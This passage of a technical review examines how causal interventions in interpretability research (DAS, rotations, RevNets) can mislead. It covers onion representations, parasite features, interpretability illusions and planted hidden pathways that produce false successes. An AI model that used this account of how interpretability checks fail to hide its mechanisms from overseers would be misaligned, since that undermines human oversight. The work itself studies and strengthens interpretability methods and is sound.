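Here $\nu_x$ is the strength of the interaction between shape and colour in the inputs, divided by the strength of shape itself, and $\nu_y$ is the same ratio for the training targets. If $\nu_x = 0.64$ and $\nu_y = 0.25$, training raises $\alpha$ from 0.22 in the raw inputs to 0.43. But $\alpha$ reaches 1 only if the inputs or the targets contain no interaction.

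In a deep image network that Yang and colleagues trained on pictures of 3D shapes, $\alpha$ changed direction during training and levelled off well below 1. $\alpha$ describes the geometry of hidden states and involves no interventions, so its link to IIA is indirect. Still, a temporary fall in the rotation score does not necessarily mean the network has switched algorithms.

They also proved that two common types of activation function make $\alpha$ lower after the function than before it, and found evidence of this in the language model Gemma 4. The left-hand side of the curve could therefore depend on where in a layer an experimenter swaps values. Sutter and colleagues intervened before the activation function in their small networks.

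### Onion representations

A late rise is worth taking seriously only if networks sometimes encode variables in ways that rotations can't isolate. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a clear example in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one token at a time and update a single hidden state, to read up to nine symbols drawn at random from a set of 30 and then repeat them. While repeating them, the network received each symbol it produced as its next input. Networks ranged from 48 to 1,024 neurons, and even the smallest repeated 95% of test sequences perfectly.

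The hypothesised algorithm had one variable for the symbol at each position. Csordás and colleagues intervened on the hidden state at the end of the reading phase, using a version of DAS that learned both a rotation and which coordinates to assign to each position. A poor choice of intervention size therefore couldn't easily explain a failure. The network had to output the whole expected sequence, so a failed method scores near 0 here instead of 0.5. They also tested an algorithm in which each variable stores a pair of neighbouring symbols.

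| Neurons | Rotations, single symbols | Rotations, pairs | Onion intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The two smallest networks could do the task, but rotations found neither kind of variable in them. The reason was in how their gates control how much of each new symbol enters the hidden state. In the 1,024-neuron network, the gates of different neurons closed sharply at different positions, which gave each position its own neurons. In the 64-neuron network, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each symbol entered the same neurons at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation.

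A single number can encode a sequence of three symbols. Let each symbol be +1 or −1, multiply the first by 1, the second by 0.4 and the third by 0.16, and add the results. The sequence (+, −, −) becomes 1 − 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.44. Because 0.44 is positive, the first symbol is +. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.56, so the second is −. Adding 0.4 leaves −0.16, so the third is −. All three variables share one coordinate, so no rotation can separate them, and swapping that coordinate replaces all three. To change only the second symbol, we add 0.8, which gives 1.24 and decodes as (+, +, −).

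The onion intervention does the same with vectors. To replace the symbol at position $j$, it computes

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^j + \beta j + b$$

where $e$ is a learned vector for each symbol, $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are learned vectors that set the scale, and $\odot$ multiplies neuron by neuron. For 64 neurons this takes 2,176 parameters, close to the 2,016 of a rotation, so the intervention doesn't succeed just because it is larger. When Csordás and colleagues fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, which removed the exponential change of scale, accuracy fell to 21%.

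They also checked whether DAS simply fails on small networks by training GRUs that did not receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence and so could not peel off one symbol at a time. On a 64-neuron network of this kind, rotations scored 0.95 for pairs, while the onion intervention scored 0.41. So rotations can work at this size, and the onion intervention doesn't fit every network.

The non-linear account also fits some networks with linear encodings. It scored 0.94 on the 1,024-neuron network, even though rotations perfectly isolated a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suspect that gradual changes of scale can imitate that network's sharper gates. A high score for a non-linear account is therefore weak evidence when a linear account scores equally well, but much stronger evidence when the linear account fails.

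The onion intervention takes the new symbol's vector from a learned table instead of from a source run, so it is also not quite another point on a trade-off curve. Csordás and colleagues show that the intervention is equivalent to a swap in onion coordinates if a probe can read the symbols from the hidden state. Their onion probe read 97% of sequences correctly at 64 neurons. An ordinary non-linear probe read only 4%, so flexibility alone was not enough. They did not try RevNets, so it is unknown whether a trade-off curve for these networks would rise late or stay flat.

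### Have researchers found the same in language models?

Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers. They suggest that small GRUs use onions to save space. Storing 30 symbols in nine positions would require 270 separate directions, while an onion needs only 30. Large language models must also fit many features into a limited hidden state, so they might face similar pressure. But a network can only read an onion's contents in order, which may make onions unsuitable for most tasks.

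Most of the non-linear encodings that researchers have reported in language models differ from onion encodings. Sutter and colleagues cite work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers arranged along a helix. A circle lies in a plane, so a rotation can align that plane with two coordinates, and the intervention can swap both. If the experimenter allowed only one coordinate, rotations might fail and the curve might rise late, but this would be because the intervention was too small. Extra coordinates don't help with an onion, because its variables share the same directions.

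Models may also encode numbers logarithmically. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) found that differences in log-magnitude explain 55–63% of the variation in distances between models' representations of numbers, compared with 8–15% for the number of digits. Linear probes still work because a smooth logarithmic curve is almost straight over short ranges. Interchange interventions are less sensitive to the scale because they copy a coordinate's value without converting it into a number. A logarithmic code along a single direction could therefore produce an early rise in the trade-off curve.

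Onion representations also require the length of a hidden state to carry information, and language models seem to use length. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares the effects of changing a hidden state's direction and changing its length, moving the state an equal distance in both cases. Changing direction did up to 42.9 times as much damage to the models' ability to predict text, but changing length did more damage to subject–verb agreement, where the drop in accuracy was up to 21.1% greater. This shows that later layers respond to length, but not that a model stores several variables at different scales along the same directions, as the small GRUs do.

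## Can a small step beyond rotations already mislead?

A jump in IIA among the linear classes may not be good evidence that the network uses the variable, even though a linear map is too simple to hold a lookup table for many inputs. *Parasite Features*, by Sutter, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, uses the class described earlier, a rotation followed by a 2×2 matrix, to make the gender of a sentence's subject push the verb towards "is" or "are" in the language model Pythia-1b, although English has no such rule.

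### Linking two unrelated directions

A discriminative direction splits hidden states into two groups by a property of the input, such as whether the subject is a man or a woman. Moving a hidden state far enough one way along a steering direction produces one kind of answer, and moving it far enough the other way produces the other kind. A parasite feature arises when a map turns differences along a discriminative direction into movement along a steering direction, even though the network doesn't connect the two.

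The paper introduces the idea with a thought experiment that adds one neuron to a model that handles English verbs correctly. The neuron is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and it has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect the output. The algorithm being tested falsely says that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are".

Two coordinates, $(g, n)$, are enough to show the effect, where $g$ is the new neuron and $n$ is the direction that already controls the verb. Suppose the model writes "are" when $n$ is positive. All subjects are singular and have $n = -0.5$, with "the man" at (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" at (1, −0.5). Suppose we then rotate by 45° and swap the coordinate $(g + n)/\sqrt 2$.

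| Base | Source | State before, $(g, n)$ | State after | Verb | Rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | woman | (−1, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) | are | are |
| woman | man | (1, −0.5) | (0, −1.5) | is | is |
| man | another man | (−1, −0.5) | unchanged | is | is |
| woman | another woman | (1, −0.5) | unchanged | is | are |

If the four cases are equally common, IIA is 0.75, compared with a no-change score of 0.5. The only failure is the swap between two women, where there is no difference to transfer and the model keeps its ordinary "is". In the real experiment, the researchers counted such a swap as correct if it did not change the odds of the two verbs.

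The rotation works here because the neuron's signal is strong. A rotation can shift $n$ by at most half the difference in $g$. If the neuron took the values −0.2 and +0.2, the best rotation would move "the man" only from $n = -0.5$ to $n = -0.3$, and the verb would stay "is". A general linear map has no such limit. With $z_1 = g$ and $z_2 = n - 2.5g$, swapping $z_1$ moves the state from (−0.2, −0.5) to (0.2, 0.5), and the verb becomes "are". The swap uses only the inert neuron's value, but inverting the map adds 2.5 times the difference in $g$ to $n$.

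### When does such a map exist?

*Parasite Features* proves that an invertible linear map can make the network match the algorithm if both directions exist, aren't parallel, and meet a separation condition. Let $\kappa$ be the amplification, the distance that a swap moves the state along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminative one. It must satisfy

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}} \;<\; \kappa \;<\; \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}}$$

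The two groups lie on opposite sides of zero, each more than $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ away from it. The largest difference within a group is $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$. Along the steering direction, $\delta_{\text{steer}}$ is the distance from zero beyond which the answer is certain, $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the largest distance from zero of any ordinary hidden state, and $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the smallest distance between any of these states and the threshold.

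The amplification must be large enough that a swap between groups changes the answer from any state, and small enough that a swap within a group leaves the answer unchanged. A suitable value exists if the values within each group are close together and the groups are far apart. Suppose the weak neuron's value varies between 0.16 and 0.24 in absolute value, so that $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ can be 0.15 and the spread is 0.08. With $n = -0.5$ and a threshold of 0.1, the limits are 0.6/0.3 = 2 and 0.4/0.08 = 5, and the amplification of 2.5 lies between them.

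Rotations can't amplify, so their version of the theorem asks for more. The separation $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ must exceed $\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_{\text{steer}}$ outright, and the average of the within-group spreads along the two directions must be smaller than $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$. The strong neuron meets these conditions and the weak one doesn't. The map swaps along the sum of the two directions, scaled to length 1. (The paper's proof uses their difference, which would push the output the wrong way.)

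Unlike the theorem on unrestricted maps, these results cover only algorithms with a suitable pair of directions. The proofs also treat a swap within a group as correct when the answer doesn't change. This assumption holds only if the network already gives the algorithm's answers on ordinary inputs. It does so for addition, but not for the false rule about gender.

### Gender and verbs in Pythia-1b

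In the Pythia-1b experiment, the researchers trained maps on 400 pairs of sentence openings, such as "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", and tested them on 50 other pairs. They swapped one coordinate at the last token of the subject. Because several continuations can be grammatical, they used a log-odds score instead of IIA. This score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the swap raises the odds of the intended verb form. A score of 0 means no change, and 2 means the odds rise about sevenfold.

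Rotations had some effect, but adding the 2×2 matrix made it stronger, with the best result at layer 4. The researchers repeated the test on two other models and give scores for these at every layer, a selection of which follows.

| Layer | GPT-2 Medium, rotations | GPT-2 Medium, with 2×2 matrix | Qwen2-1.5B, rotations | Qwen2-1.5B, with 2×2 matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.43 | 2.38 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
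| 4 | 1.89 | 1.80 | 2.03 | 2.05 |
| 8 | 1.65 | 1.28 | 1.29 | 1.82 |
| 12 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 1.53 | 2.55 |
| 16 | 1.67 | 0.77 | 1.67 | 2.06 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 1.66 | 2.06 |
| Best layer | 2.53 | 2.46 | 2.03 | 2.83 |

Qwen2-1.5B shows the same pattern as Pythia-1b. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations do just as well as the larger class and multiply the odds of the nonsensical verb form by up to about 12.5, so rotations can mislead too. The larger class contains every rotation, so its lower scores in some GPT-2 layers must come from poor training or overfitting. The paper does not explain why GPT-2 Medium differs from the other two models.

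### The carry in two-digit addition

That parasite is harmless in practice because nobody would propose that gender controls verb number. The second experiment uses a variable that researchers have proposed. The MIB benchmark includes an algorithm for two-digit addition with an inner node, "carry-one", that is true when the ones digits add up to more than 9. In one example, the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which has none. After the source's carry-one value replaces the base's, the model should answer 81.

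Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of these sums right, but rotations can't align it with the carry. A map with the 2×2 matrix worked well, and it worked best at layer 20. The map was trained on 34,400 pairs and tested on 1,000 others, so it had not simply memorised its examples.

A trade-off curve for this variable would jump at the first step beyond rotations. The obvious explanation is that the model stores the carry in a linear form that rotations are slightly too rigid to isolate. The researchers tested this explanation in three ways.

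They first mapped the two coordinates that the matrix acts on. For each point on a grid, they took a random test sum, moved its hidden state to that point and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry formed two separate groups along one diagonal. Moving along the other diagonal raised or lowered the answer by 10. Both groups of ordinary sums lay in a middle region where the answer didn't change. The map for the gender rule looked the same. But for genuine subject-verb number agreement, singular prompts lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural prompts in the region that produces plural ones.

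The paper treats the right angle between the two diagonals as a sign of parasitism. The position of the prompts is arguably better evidence, because an invertible linear map can change angles but not which output region a prompt lies in.

The second test was to remove both coordinates from the hidden state and let the model continue.

| Removed at layer 20 | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
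| The two coordinates found by the map | 98.8% |
| Two random coordinates (ten trials) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 produce a carry. If the model depended on these coordinates to detect carries, removing them should have spoiled a large share of its answers. The loss was 0.3 points, slightly more than for random coordinates, so the model may use them a little. The paper cautions that language models can compensate for a missing component, so a small loss is strong evidence that the coordinates are unused, but not proof. This test couldn't be run on the gender rule because the model doesn't follow that rule.

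In the third and most telling test, the researchers kept the carry as the input property but had it add or subtract some number $n$ other than 10 in the answer. With $n = 7$, for instance, the swap above should give 84. No sensible method of addition has such a variable, yet the maps reached an accuracy of at least 96.6% for every $n$ from 1 to 9. Success with $n = 10$ is therefore very weak evidence about how Llama adds. The test doesn't rule out a carry variable, though, since the model could store one elsewhere or in a non-linear form.

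A further experiment suggests that such pairs of directions are easy to find. Llama judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", and the map made the judgement depend on whether the noun concerned food or entertainment. The map multiplied the odds of the intended answer by about 37 on nouns and adjectives that were not in its training data. Researchers don't yet know how often parasites pass for variables they care about. The definition is also partly informal, because there is no precise criterion for when two directions in a network operate independently.

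### How to read an early jump

A sharp rise within the linear classes can thus mean either that the network uses the variable or that it merely keeps the two groups of inputs apart and has a direction that changes the answer. Curves that go straight from rotations to RevNets can't show where the rise occurs, so a reader may attribute a gain to non-linear encoding when a 2×2 matrix would have produced it.

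An untrained reference network may not expose the problem. Parasites depend on tight groups of inputs and a direction that reliably changes the answer, and training may create both. The reference curve could then stay low while the trained network's curve rises, and the gap would look like evidence for the algorithm. *Parasite Features* tests only trained models, so this is a conjecture. A better reference is the same trained network tested against an absurd algorithm that uses the same input property, such as a carry that changes the answer by 7.

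It also helps to report how strongly the map amplifies, as measured by the nuclear norm described earlier. This is about 2.7 for the linear map in the weak neuron example and 1 for a rotation. A high value is a warning, but a value of 1 doesn't guarantee a sound result, because a rotation also gave a misleading result in the strong neuron example.

### The earlier dispute over illusions

The argument about spurious directions began with rotations. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described a swap that works by combining a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but can't affect the output, and a dormant direction, which could affect the output but normally doesn't vary. They called the result an interpretability illusion.

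Their smallest example has three hidden neurons. The input $x$ gives the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third neuron carries the signal, the first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant. If the base is 1 and the source is 5, swapping along the direction halfway between the first two neurons changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. Swapping the third neuron also gives 5, so we can't tell from the output which swap used the pathway the network normally uses.

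They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the task of naming the recipient of a gift. They used DAS to find two directions for the order of the names, one in an MLP layer (a block of neurons that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task) and one in the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output). For each swap, they measured how much of the model's log-odds in favour of the right name disappeared, and how often the model switched to the other name.

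| What the swap replaced | Log-odds removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that three key attention heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

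In the MLP layer, most of the effect came from a part of the direction that can't reach the output. Replacing the whole layer slightly helped the model. Makelov and colleagues found similar directions even after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, which suggests that the directions depend little on what the layer learned. They advised researchers to work in the residual stream, where no signal at that token can bypass the swap, and to check more than the final output.

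*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejected the label. It argued that variation in directions that later layers ignore is normal, so a faithful direction may contain some of it. In the three-neuron network, even the third neuron fails the test. Without its disconnected part, the swap from 1 to 5 gives 1.8, only 20% of the full change. By the same calculation, the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40%, so the test wrongly ranks it above the third neuron. This ranking depends on leaving each shortened direction at its reduced length. If both are scaled back to length 1, both swaps give 5 again, and the test can't distinguish them.

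Wu and colleagues also interpret the GPT-2 results differently. They think switching only 4.2% of answers means that DAS found nothing in the MLP layer, and their own runs gave similar figures of 4% there and 70% in the residual stream. They objected that the log-odds measure can show a large effect even when no answer changes. On this measure, lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a decrease of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often share one signal, so three such effects together would switch the answer. A second experiment, on factual recall, is harder to defend because each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, which invites overfitting.

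The two sides agreed that DAS works in the residual stream, and others took this as a safeguard. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) cites its use of the residual stream as one reason to trust its own swaps. But the parasites in Pythia and Llama are in the residual stream. Part of Wu and colleagues' objection also doesn't apply to them, because the case against them doesn't rest on a disconnected direction. The feature is spurious because of its link to the verb, though the model may well use the subject's gender elsewhere, for instance to predict a pronoun.

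### Hidden states outside their normal range

An interchange intervention can also mislead by creating a state that no input produces, like the −0.5 in the hand-built equality network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that this is nearly unavoidable. For example, if the ordinary states fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. This divergence is harmless to many claims if later layers ignore it, but pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that ordinary inputs of that kind never use.

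One of the paper's examples adds the average difference between two classes to a hidden state of class B, to turn it into class A. A later neuron computes

$$\max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

This neuron is inactive for every ordinary state. The intervention changes (0, 0, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which gives the neuron a value of 0.5. The network then outputs A, but only because of this neuron, which plays no part in recognising A.

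As a remedy, the paper adds to the DAS objective a penalty that pulls each altered state towards the average of ordinary states with the same values of the algorithm's variables. On a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. According to the paper, the penalty reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't remove it, and the work offers no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

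Parasite features make that distinction harder to draw, because the model may use their steering direction on other inputs. In the example with the strong neuron, the swap changes $n$ to 0.5, which could be a normal value for a plural subject.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how well distance from ordinary states identifies misleading successes. They built hidden pathways into four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so switching them off after an intervention showed whether its success had depended on them. On a task about "he" and "she", two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance, so the misleading successes tended to lie closer to ordinary states than the genuine ones.

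DAS's optimization favored the planted pathways. When these pathways drove individual neurons outside their usual range, they supplied more than half of the margin in 81–100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task. On subject–verb agreement, where the models' own signal is stronger, that share ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 Small to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

Liu and Chen found little sign of the problem in unmodified models, where at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. The exception was verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of the remaining successes looked suspicious after they barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Without a planted pathway, they couldn't confirm the cause. The same check caught 80–94% of misleading successes when planted pathways pushed single neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when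 every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. The check could likewise miss a parasite feature that steers along a direction the model normally uses.

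## Which held-out tests keep a curve honest?

The map that made Llama's sums follow a spurious carry rule also worked on sums it was not trained on, so testing it on new examples did not reveal that the rule was spurious. How much such a test can reveal depends on what is new about the examples. A new sentence may contain familiar names, and even one with new names may use a familiar kind of swap. The same maps on the same network can therefore produce different trade-off curves, depending on what the experimenter held out.

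### New sentences and new names

In their main experiments on naming the recipient of a gift, Sutter and colleagues used different sentences for training and testing, but the same names appeared in both. A map could be trained on many sentences about Anna and Ben and then tested on a new one in which Ben gives Anna something else. For the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, they repeated the experiment with separate sets of names for training and testing.

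| Model and map | New sentences, familiar names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, RevNet | Perfect | No alignment found |
| Trained, RevNet | Perfect or nearly so | Perfect |
| Trained, rotations | Close to perfect | Fairly high |

The paper's discussion section describes this result as a failure of the map to generalise to new names, without limiting it to untrained models. In the appendix that reports the experiment, however, the failure occurs in the untrained model, while the trained one keeps a perfect IIA under the RevNet. The appendix is the better guide because it contains the scores.

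The RevNet distinguished the trained model from the untrained one when tested on new names but not on familiar ones, although the map class was the same. A high score from a rich map can therefore be informative, depending partly on the test data.

A plausible explanation is that an untrained network's hidden state carries traces of each name, but not in a format that names share. The map can learn how "Anna" is represented when the name appears first and when it appears second, but this doesn't help with a name the map has never seen. Training may give names a shared format, so that a map fitted to some of them also works on others.

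That would make it easier to generalise on a trained network, whether or not the network uses the variable. The parasite that tied sentiment to food and entertainment also worked on nouns that were not in its map's training data. Passing the name test is good evidence against memorised names, but much weaker evidence that the model uses the order of the names to choose its answer.

The result also covers only one model size and two map classes, so each curve has two points. It does not show whether a map trained on many more names would find a general rule for the untrained model.

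Sutter and colleagues replaced the names in both the base and the source. Replacing them in only one could show where a map goes wrong. New names only in the source would test whether the map can read the order from an unfamiliar hidden state, and new names only in the base would test whether it can write the order into one.

### Memorising the answers and computing them

The equality task shows the limits of a split by entities. Its objects are random vectors, so practically every object in the test set is new. The most complex RevNet still scored above 0.8 on an untrained network, which it can't have done by remembering particular objects. More likely, it learned a rule for comparing two vectors that also works on new ones.

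Sutter and colleagues' RevNet could memorise 1,000 training swaps on the algorithm that copies the first object, but not 1,280,000.

This is unsurprising given the ratio of training data to parameters. A RevNet with ten blocks of width 16 has about 5,600 parameters on a 16-neuron layer, if each of its small networks has one hidden layer. The small training set has about one yes-or-no answer for every five or six parameters, while the large one has about 230 per parameter.

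The same kind of RevNet scored close to 1 for the two equalities after training on 1,280,000 swaps. That is apparently far more than it could memorise, so it must have relied on some regularity in either the network or the task.

Two training-set sizes are too few to find the size above which a map can no longer memorise its training data. An experimenter could find this limit by training the richest map on the curve at a series of sizes, and then train every class on a set well above it. Below the limit, a training score near 1 is almost uninformative, so the experimenter has to rely on the held-out data. Above it, a map could still score well by computing the variable with a general rule, and no choice of new names or objects will reliably catch that.

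### Withholding combinations

When an algorithm has two variables, an experimenter can train the map on swaps of one variable at a time and test it on swaps of both. For example, an algorithm might store whether the left pair matches ($L$) and whether the right pair matches ($R$), and then compare the two. In the base below, only the right pair matches. The left pair matches in source 1, and the right pair does not match in source 2.

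| Swap | $L$ | $R$ | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | False | True | False |
| $L$ from source 1 | True | True | True |
| $R$ from source 2 | False | False | True |
| Both | True | False | False |

Either swap alone changes the answer to True, but both together leave it at False. A map whose two swaps each merely pushed the output towards True would get both single swaps right and the joint one wrong.

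A lookup-table map would fail for a different reason. Suppose a network has 16 inputs, each with its own hidden state, and the map has three coordinates, one assigned to $L$, one to $R$, and one unassigned. For each input, all three coordinates hold that input's serial number. An altered state can combine serial numbers from different inputs, so there are $16^3 = 4{,}096$ possible states.

Single swaps cover only the states in which the number for $L$ or the number for $R$ still agrees with the unassigned one. There are $256 + 256 - 16 = 496$ of these. Nothing in training determines what the map does with the other 3,600. If half of them happen to give the right answer, IIA on joint swaps comes to

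$$\frac{496 + 1{,}800}{4{,}096} \approx 0.56$$

With more inputs it would fall towards 0.5. If the network keeps $L$ and $R$ in those coordinates and uses them as the algorithm does, joint swaps should work without further training.

The unassigned coordinate is essential. If $L$ and $R$ together cover every coordinate, a joint swap replaces the base's entire hidden state. The result is the same hidden state as using source 2 as the base and swapping in $L$ from source 1, and the algorithm predicts the same answer in both cases. The held-out joint swaps would then only duplicate single swaps.

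When Sutter and colleagues tracked equality networks through training, they gave each variable eight of the 16 neurons, leaving none unused. A useful test on those networks would need smaller interventions, such as four coordinates per variable with eight left over.

Their experiments did not hold out joint swaps. For the two-equality algorithm, a third of the interventions in both the training and test data replaced $L$, a third replaced $R$ and a third replaced both. They used the same mixture for the two algorithms in the task with three pairs of objects. The published IIA averages over the three kinds of swap. If there are unassigned coordinates, a map could get every swap of one variable right, do no better than chance on joint swaps, and still score 0.83. Reporting a separate score for each kind would reveal this without any change to the training data.

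An experimenter can also withhold particular pairs of values. With six continents, the continent task has 30 ordered pairs of different continents. The training data could leave out six of these, such as Asia swapped into an African city, chosen so that each continent is missing once as a source and once as a base. Every continent would still appear in both roles during training. If the map fails on the missing pairs, it has probably learned particular swaps instead of a variable.

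A third option is to hold out pairings of sentence types. Some of the sentences about recipients describe giving and others describe saying. A map could be trained only on swaps within each type, then tested on swaps between types. Failure would suggest that the coordinates carry information about the sentence besides the order of the names.

These tests are harder to pass than a random split, but a map that computes the algorithm's variables itself could still pass them. Suppose a RevNet has learned to compare the objects in an untrained equality network and writes the two results into its own coordinates. Single swaps already produce all four combinations of True and False for $L$ and $R$, so the inverse map can learn from them which answer each combination requires. Joint swaps would then add no new combinations.

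### Benchmarks and the inputs on which swaps succeed

"Held-out accuracy" can refer to any of these splits, so a reader needs to know what each curve held out before comparing two of them. The RAVEL benchmark measures whether an intervention can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's language, while leaving its country or time zone alone. On RAVEL and on the city task in the MIB benchmark, a score on unseen cities would support a stronger claim than a score on unseen pairings of familiar cities.

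A single average also doesn't show which swaps failed. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a map on Llama-3.1-8B to isolate the language attribute in RAVEL. They used a version of DAS that trains on all the attributes together, so that a swap should change only the language. IIA on held-out data was only 14.3%. To find out why, they looked for groups of inputs on which the map worked.

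Li and colleagues start with inputs that the network answers correctly, so that the network's own errors don't count against the map. They then build a graph in which each input is a point and two inputs are connected if swapping works in both directions for every variable. They accept a group of inputs if at least 98% of its pairs are connected. Finding the largest such group exactly is impractical, so they grow one from each of the ten best-connected inputs and keep the largest.

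Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. This is the held-out test, and the method needs it because the search picks inputs whose swaps succeeded, so some groups will look perfect by luck alone. If each pair among 1,000 inputs were connected with probability 1/2, the largest group with every pair connected would still have about 15 members.

The method worked well on a task in which the language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct reads ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and answers a question about one of them. The hypothesised variable was the position of the relevant statement in the list. Only 24% of input pairs were connected overall. The large group consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, while questions about the middle of the list fell outside it.

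A rule based on position alone selected a group of new inputs with an IIA of 90%, and a classifier using features of the model's hidden state selected one with 98%. These are strong results if the four positions are equally common in the group, because a swap that did nothing would then be right only about a quarter of the time. They suggest that the model uses position in this way near the ends of the list, which is a narrower claim than the original hypothesis.

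For languages, the groups that emerged consisted almost entirely of cities that share a language, one group English and one Spanish, each with an IIA of about 98%. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer at "English", so a swap that did nothing would also give the right answer. The no-change score within such a group is essentially 1, so the 98% is no evidence that the map found a language variable there. Li and colleagues conclude that the map fails to capture language in general, and the no-change score suggests an even less favourable reading.

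One of their smaller experiments has both kinds of group. They trained GPT-2 Small to compute $(o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$, where each $o$ is True or False, and found a place where a map for the final answer reached an IIA of about 0.78. In one group, $o_1 \wedge o_2$ was always False, so the answer was $o_3$. Swaps there could change the answer, and their success showed that the coordinates carried $o_3$. In the other group, $o_1 \wedge o_2$ was always True, so the answer was always True and no swap should have changed it.

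The split was still useful because it pointed to $o_1 \wedge o_2$ as a variable missing from the hypothesis. Li and colleagues added it, repeated the search and recovered the full formula. But a high score within a group should be reported with that group's own no-change score.

Every map class on a trade-off curve should also be tested on the same group of inputs. If each class were tested on inputs that suited it, the curve would mix differences between maps with differences between test sets.

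### How many swaps are enough?

The test swaps are only a sample, even when the split is a good one. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats IIA as an estimate of a long-run average, the share of swaps that would succeed if we kept drawing inputs and interventions from stated distributions. For $n$ independent swaps, with $n$ fixed in advance, the measured score lies within

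$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of that average with probability at least $1 - \delta$. At 95% confidence the margin is 0.014 for 10,000 swaps, the size of the test sets for the small networks of Sutter and colleagues. For 50 questions, as in MIB's multiple-choice test sets, it is 0.19.

The stated distribution of interventions matters as much as the margin. In one experiment, Asiaee compared a network for recognising handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 units in a hidden layer. The two agreed on 99.0% of trials when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Changing the proportion of joint swaps could likewise move every point on a trade-off curve, even if the maps stayed the same.

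The formula above also assumes that nobody looks at the results early. An experimenter who checks the score every hundred swaps, and stops when it looks good, has many chances to be misled. To allow for this, Asiaee divides the permitted error among all possible stopping points, giving the $n$th a share of

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

These shares add up to $\delta$. Replacing $\delta$ with $\delta_n$ gives a margin that holds at every $n$ at once, but it widens the interval from 0.014 to 0.034 at 10,000 swaps.

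When nearly all swaps succeed, a method based on imaginary bets is much more efficient. For each candidate value $m$ of the true average, it starts with a stake of 1 and updates it after every swap:

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t (B_t - m)\big)$$

Here $B_t$ is 1 if swap $t$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, and $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet, which we set before seeing the result. If $m$ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. At 95% confidence we can therefore reject $m$ as soon as the stake reaches 20.

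Suppose every swap succeeds and we want to show that the true IIA is above 0.9. Asiaee limits the bets to one half, so each success multiplies the stake against $m = 0.9$ by at most $1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 1.05$. The stake must grow by a factor of 20, and $1.05^{62}$ is just over 20, so we need at least 62 successes in a row. In the experiments, a case with no failures took 64 swaps, while the wider margin required 889.

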